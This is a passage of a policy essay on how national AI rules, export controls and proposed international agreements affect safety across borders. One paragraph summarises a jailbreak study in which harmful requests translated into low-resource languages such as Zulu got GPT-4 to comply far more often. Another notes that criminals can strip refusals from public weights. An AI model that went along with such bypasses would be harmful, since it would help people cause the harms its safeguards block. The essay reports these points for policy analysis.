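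It would help to know how much use there had been, because researchers need both crashes and miles to calculate a crash rate. The equivalent for AI might be serious incidents per million hours of work by agents. Developers already hold the usage data, but none of the duties compared earlier requires them to publish it. A rule requiring publication could cost little and would help later research more than another general description of safety policy.

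Very rare harms are hard to measure even with good data. Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes from 2021 to 2024. According to Teoh and colleagues, they drove 50 million miles, and human drivers have about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have driven that far without a fatal crash about a third of the time. Waymo's record on injuries is convincing because injuries are common enough to count. Nobody can build up such a record for AI-assisted pandemics, so studies of licensed products support licensing more strongly for everyday harms than for the catastrophes its advocates mostly have in mind.

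AI products also change after approval. The FDA has started letting companies get planned device changes approved in advance, but Rost notes that most AI devices still use fixed algorithms. In the records he reviewed, the agency had not authorized any device based on generative AI. Approving a product mainly because it resembles an older one is also risky. Under the FDA's 510(k) route, a recalled device can serve as the comparison for a new one if its maker withdrew it voluntarily, according to Windecker and colleagues. The exception for similar models in the EU's Code of Practice carries the same risk.

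Medicine and transport had accepted ways of measuring harm before their regulators asked for evidence about AI. Testers of general-purpose models still disagree about what their results mean. This makes it hard to set a pass mark, but it hinders inspections less, because they can start by checking whether a company did what it said it would. Random inspections could never produce clear statistics about half a dozen frontier developers, but they could for the thousands of employers, banks and schools that will have duties under the AI Act's high-risk rules from December 2027. If regulators inspected a random selection of them from the start, Europe could learn within a few years whether enforcing those rules reduces harm.

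## How one country's rules affect safety elsewhere

Random inspections in Europe would mostly show how well the rules protect Europeans. But frontier models have users almost everywhere, and one country's rules can affect people elsewhere in four ways. A developer may apply the strictest country's rule worldwide, or it may keep its product out of that country. A government may cut off foreign users. And users may switch to models that the rule doesn't cover.

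### One rule for every market

In what the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the "Brussels effect", a company follows EU rules to sell in Europe, then applies them everywhere because one product is cheaper to make than two. Other governments may later copy the rules.

How much one country's AI rules affect safety elsewhere should depend on how easily a developer can offer different versions of its product in different countries. If a rule leads a developer to train its model to refuse questions about pathogens, people get those refusals wherever they use the model. Keeping a second version without them would cost money and gain the developer little. A separate filter is much easier to switch on for one country only, which is how X said it would handle Grok's sexualized images. People abroad should therefore gain more from rules that change the model or protect its weights than from rules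 about what a service may show.

Published documents are also available abroad. A researcher in Nairobi can read the training summaries that Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote for the EU. But incident reports mostly stay with the officials who receive them, so a Brazilian bank might never hear about a failure that OpenAI reported to the EU or California.

CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains why European and American rules for frontier models look so similar. It finds that the frameworks evolved together between late 2023 and 2025, with many of the same people involved. The first influential document was a US executive order, issued by President Biden in October 2023.

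The compute thresholds support this account. Biden's order used 10^26 FLOP, and EU negotiators, who knew of that figure, chose 10^25. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all use 10^26, as does a Chinese draft on export controls from October 2026. Governments copying the EU would more likely have chosen 10^25. Governments have continued to adopt the threshold in Biden's order since President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

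China is also moving toward safety frameworks, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to test their models before release, and five others signed an updated version the following July. But these commitments are voluntary, and Zhang and colleagues argue for making such frameworks compulsory. China's binding rules still concentrate on content and ordinary security.

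The EU may have had more influence on what companies do than on what other governments enact. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that company safety frameworks matched much of the EU's Code of Practice. But company frameworks had also helped shape the EU's rules.

### Products that reached Europe late

Strict rules can also keep a product out of a market. Tao and colleagues mention that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty, and link this to the AI Act. However, most of the best-known delays of AI products in Europe had other causes.

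| Product | US release | EU release | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Privacy |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image models | September 2024 | License excludes EU developers | Mainly privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Unclear |

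All these releases came before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. The Act could have delayed them only if companies were preparing for it early. Five well-known delays are also a poor sample, because the press rarely reports that a model launched in Europe and the United States on the same day.

In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would withhold its upcoming image-reading models from the EU. Axios reported that the obstacle was privacy law, which left Meta unsure whether it could train on Europeans' posts. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, where privacy law is almost the same but Meta found the regulator more predictable. This suggests that the AI Act was not the reason, but the evidence is inconclusive because Britain has no AI Act either.

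Apple's delay is easier to attribute to a single law. Mac owners in the EU could use Apple Intelligence in October 2024, but iPhone owners had to wait until March 2025. The same privacy and AI laws applied to both devices. The Digital Markets Act, a competition law, covered Apple's phone software but not its Mac software, and Apple named that law as its reason for the delay.

A delay makes people safer only if the product is dangerous or the company improves it in the meantime. Meta's exclusion was badly designed to protect people. The Llama 3.2 license barred developers based in the EU from using the image models, but it allowed Europeans to use products that foreign companies had built with them. Europeans could therefore be exposed to the models' faults while European researchers had no license to work on the models.

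### Governments that restrict exports

The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models is the most drastic attempt so far by a government to cut off foreign users. A cut-off takes a tool away from foreign attackers, but also from hospitals and banks abroad that want to find their own security flaws before attackers do. Because Anthropic had to shut off everyone, it is hard to tell from this case which effect would be larger.

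Chinese officials have also considered limiting foreign access to the country's best models, and discussed the idea with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a July report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. The consultancy Trivium China noted that Washington was also moving to restrict the same Chinese models.

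The draft that the commerce and science ministries published on October 16 was milder. It lists 23 AI technologies. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a large model's core technology would be restricted if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters or ranks in the world's top ten. Exporting restricted technology would need a license, but there are broad exceptions. The table is based on the ministry's explanation in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026).

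| How a foreigner gets a restricted Chinese model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| By downloading a new open-weight release | The developer gets a license automatically |
| From the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | The developer may get a license automatically |
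| As an unpublished model on the customer's own servers | The developer needs a license |

In 荣's examples, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the parameter limit, but their open versions escape the controls. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the limit, but it is closed and so is not exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the limit but would be covered because of its ranking, except that its weights are also public.

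If the aim is to protect people outside China, the draft's controls mostly restrict the wrong people. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards would download public weights and remove the refusals, which the draft allows. The controls would instead affect users such as a foreign bank that wants a private copy of an unpublished model. They make more sense as a way to keep technology and ownership in China. 荣 connects them to Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Beijing blocked the deal in April 2026.

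The draft includes some safety measures. It would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and modify malicious code and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Even an automatic license gives Beijing a procedure it could tighten later if it became worried about a particular open-weight release.

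The consultation closed on November 15. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any listed technology, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

### Models that no border stops

The American testing framework of August 2026 also leaves out open-weight models. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that two people who attended a White House meeting on August 4 confirmed that officials had told companies this. CAISI tests Chinese open-weight models, but usually after they are available for anyone to download.

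The EU's rules are stricter as written, because developers of open-weight models with systemic risk have the same main duties as developers of closed ones. If such an open-weight model proved dangerous, the Commission could order its developer to withdraw it. The order would stop official downloads and perhaps keep European companies from selling products based on the model, but it wouldn't remove the copies already on people's computers.

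Open-weight models therefore limit how long a national restriction can delay access to an ability. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by eight months. If that gap is typical, a government that completely blocked a new closed model would keep that model's abilities from most attackers for about eight months. A permanent ban would gain no more time unless it also slowed open-weight developers, who sometimes train their models on closed models' answers.

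It is less clear that strict rules have driven users to open-weight models. AsiaOne attributes the growth of Chinese models abroad to lower prices and better performance since early 2025, long before Washington restricted any American model. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, too short for most companies to rebuild their products around another model. But it may have led some foreign customers to keep a downloadable model in reserve.

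### Countries that neither build nor test frontier models

Most countries have no frontier developer and no staff who can test a frontier model. CSIS observes that people from the Global South were "conspicuously absent" from the discussions that shaped the American and European frameworks. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), lists AI safety institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. None of these is in Africa or Latin America, although Kenya has joined the international network of such institutes.

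The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) lists foreign-built AI that undermines national sovereignty and civil liberties as a risk to member states. It recommends that they build their own skills and cooperate, which is sensible but will take time.

A country with a large market has more immediate options. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of noncompliance. Meta switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil. At the end of August the authority lifted the ban after Meta agreed to tell users about the training and let them object. Brazil got this concession without having a frontier developer, but it relied on privacy law and had one of the world's largest populations of WhatsApp users. If a country with a much smaller market, such as Malawi, passed the same law, Meta might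 leave.

Smaller countries depend on what other governments and AI companies do. Under risk-tiered rules, they benefit when a developer fixes its model for everyone, but the protections for particular uses apply only in the jurisdiction that adopted them. From December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk rules will protect a job applicant in Berlin, while an applicant in Accra whose employer uses the same model will have only Ghanaian law. Voluntary commitments such as those made in Seoul cover users everywhere on the same terms, but no country can enforce them.

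Licensing could do more for countries with small regulators if they could rely on licenses issued elsewhere. Many small drug regulators already use reviews by the FDA or its European counterpart instead of repeating them. They can do this because those agencies publish much of their reasoning. Kenyan regulators cannot rely on American tests of AI models in the same way, because the US government classifies the benchmark. China publishes its filing standard, but passing it mostly shows that a chatbot suits the Chinese public.

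Tests run in one country may also miss problems in another. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to help with 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. GPT-4 is long out of date, and developers may have closed much of this gap, but American or Chinese officials have little reason to check.

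China's offer to poorer countries focuses more on access to technology than on protection from harm. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Under China's draft, members would get easier terms for the technology they need for training, sharing and joint rule-making.

### Ways to join national systems together

Researchers have proposed several ways for countries to share the work of overseeing AI. These proposals differ mainly in what governments would have to verify and who could block them.

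| Proposal | What someone must verify | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evaluations | That testers had the real model, with the safeguards customers get | The developer, or a government that keeps results secret |
| Mutual recognition of tests | That the other country's testers are competent and independent | Any government that prefers its own test |
| International certification | That each state enforces its rules, and that AI chips are where their owners say | States that make the chips, or that reject inspections |
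| Conditional treaty | How much compute each training run uses, and whether its risks are acceptable | Any state with a frontier developer |

Shared evaluations already happen. For example, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, and they needed no permission because Moonshot AI had published the model's weights. The developer of a closed model decides who can test it, unless a law requires access.

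Mutual recognition of test results would save developers from repeating similar tests in every market, but a second test can catch flaws that the first one missed. If one country's test misses a dangerous flaw one time in five, and a second country's test is equally good and fully independent, both will miss it only one time in 25. Countries that accept each other's results instead of running their own tests lose this added protection. For frontier models, it would probably be better for two or three strong institutes to test separately and for everyone else to rely on their results.

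Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify national regulators instead of licensing companies, and states without certified rules could not import advanced chips. To check compliance, inspectors could keep a register of chips, audit a random selection, and send some of them coded challenges. A chip that did not respond in time might be in use for a secret training run, and the inspector would learn nothing about its other work. The agency would also promote research and share AI's benefits, which would give countries without developers a reason to join.

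Like Belfield's domestic proposals, his plan would work only while frontier models need huge numbers of chips from a few suppliers. The United States already restricts China's access to chips, and AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies are finding workarounds, so the threat of losing chips may not persuade Beijing. Belfield expects that building such institutions could take years or decades.

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would set a compute threshold for strict oversight. Auditors would examine models above the threshold, along with the developer's security and management, and an international network of safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Earlier treaty proposals set the threshold between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. The lowest figure would cover a model trained with as much compute as GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, which Belfield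 puts at 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

The treaty's hardest problem is deciding when to pause. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. In the debate that Scholefield and colleagues review, one side therefore wants tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous, while the other wants developers to prove that it is safe. Who bears the burden of proof matters more than the threshold, because with today's tests a treaty that required proof of danger would rarely stop anyone, while one that required proof of safety might stop every frontier developer.

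### Where the talks stood in late 2026

European leaders asked for global rules in the autumn. In September Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for slower development of frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Later that month António Costa, who chairs the EU leaders' meetings, told the UN General Assembly that the UN should play a "central role" in setting standards (The Brussels Times, *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts*, 2026).

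EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on November 13 and spent much of it on investment. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that the Commission plans seven large computing centers at a cost of about €30 billion, and that leaders will return to AI governance in February 2027. The day before the meeting, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported on a dispute over a separate American plan.

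The EU is renewing its push for a global pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and argues that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders. Von der Leyen accepts that it will take time. The new Congress could pass domestic rules that fit better with Europe's, but they would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The groups that want full enforcement of the AI Act have also asked the EU to back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board.

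The United States and China have agreed on less demanding steps. In September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. To use the channel, neither country has to open its laboratories or accept the other's tests. It could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network and the company noticed.

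President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.
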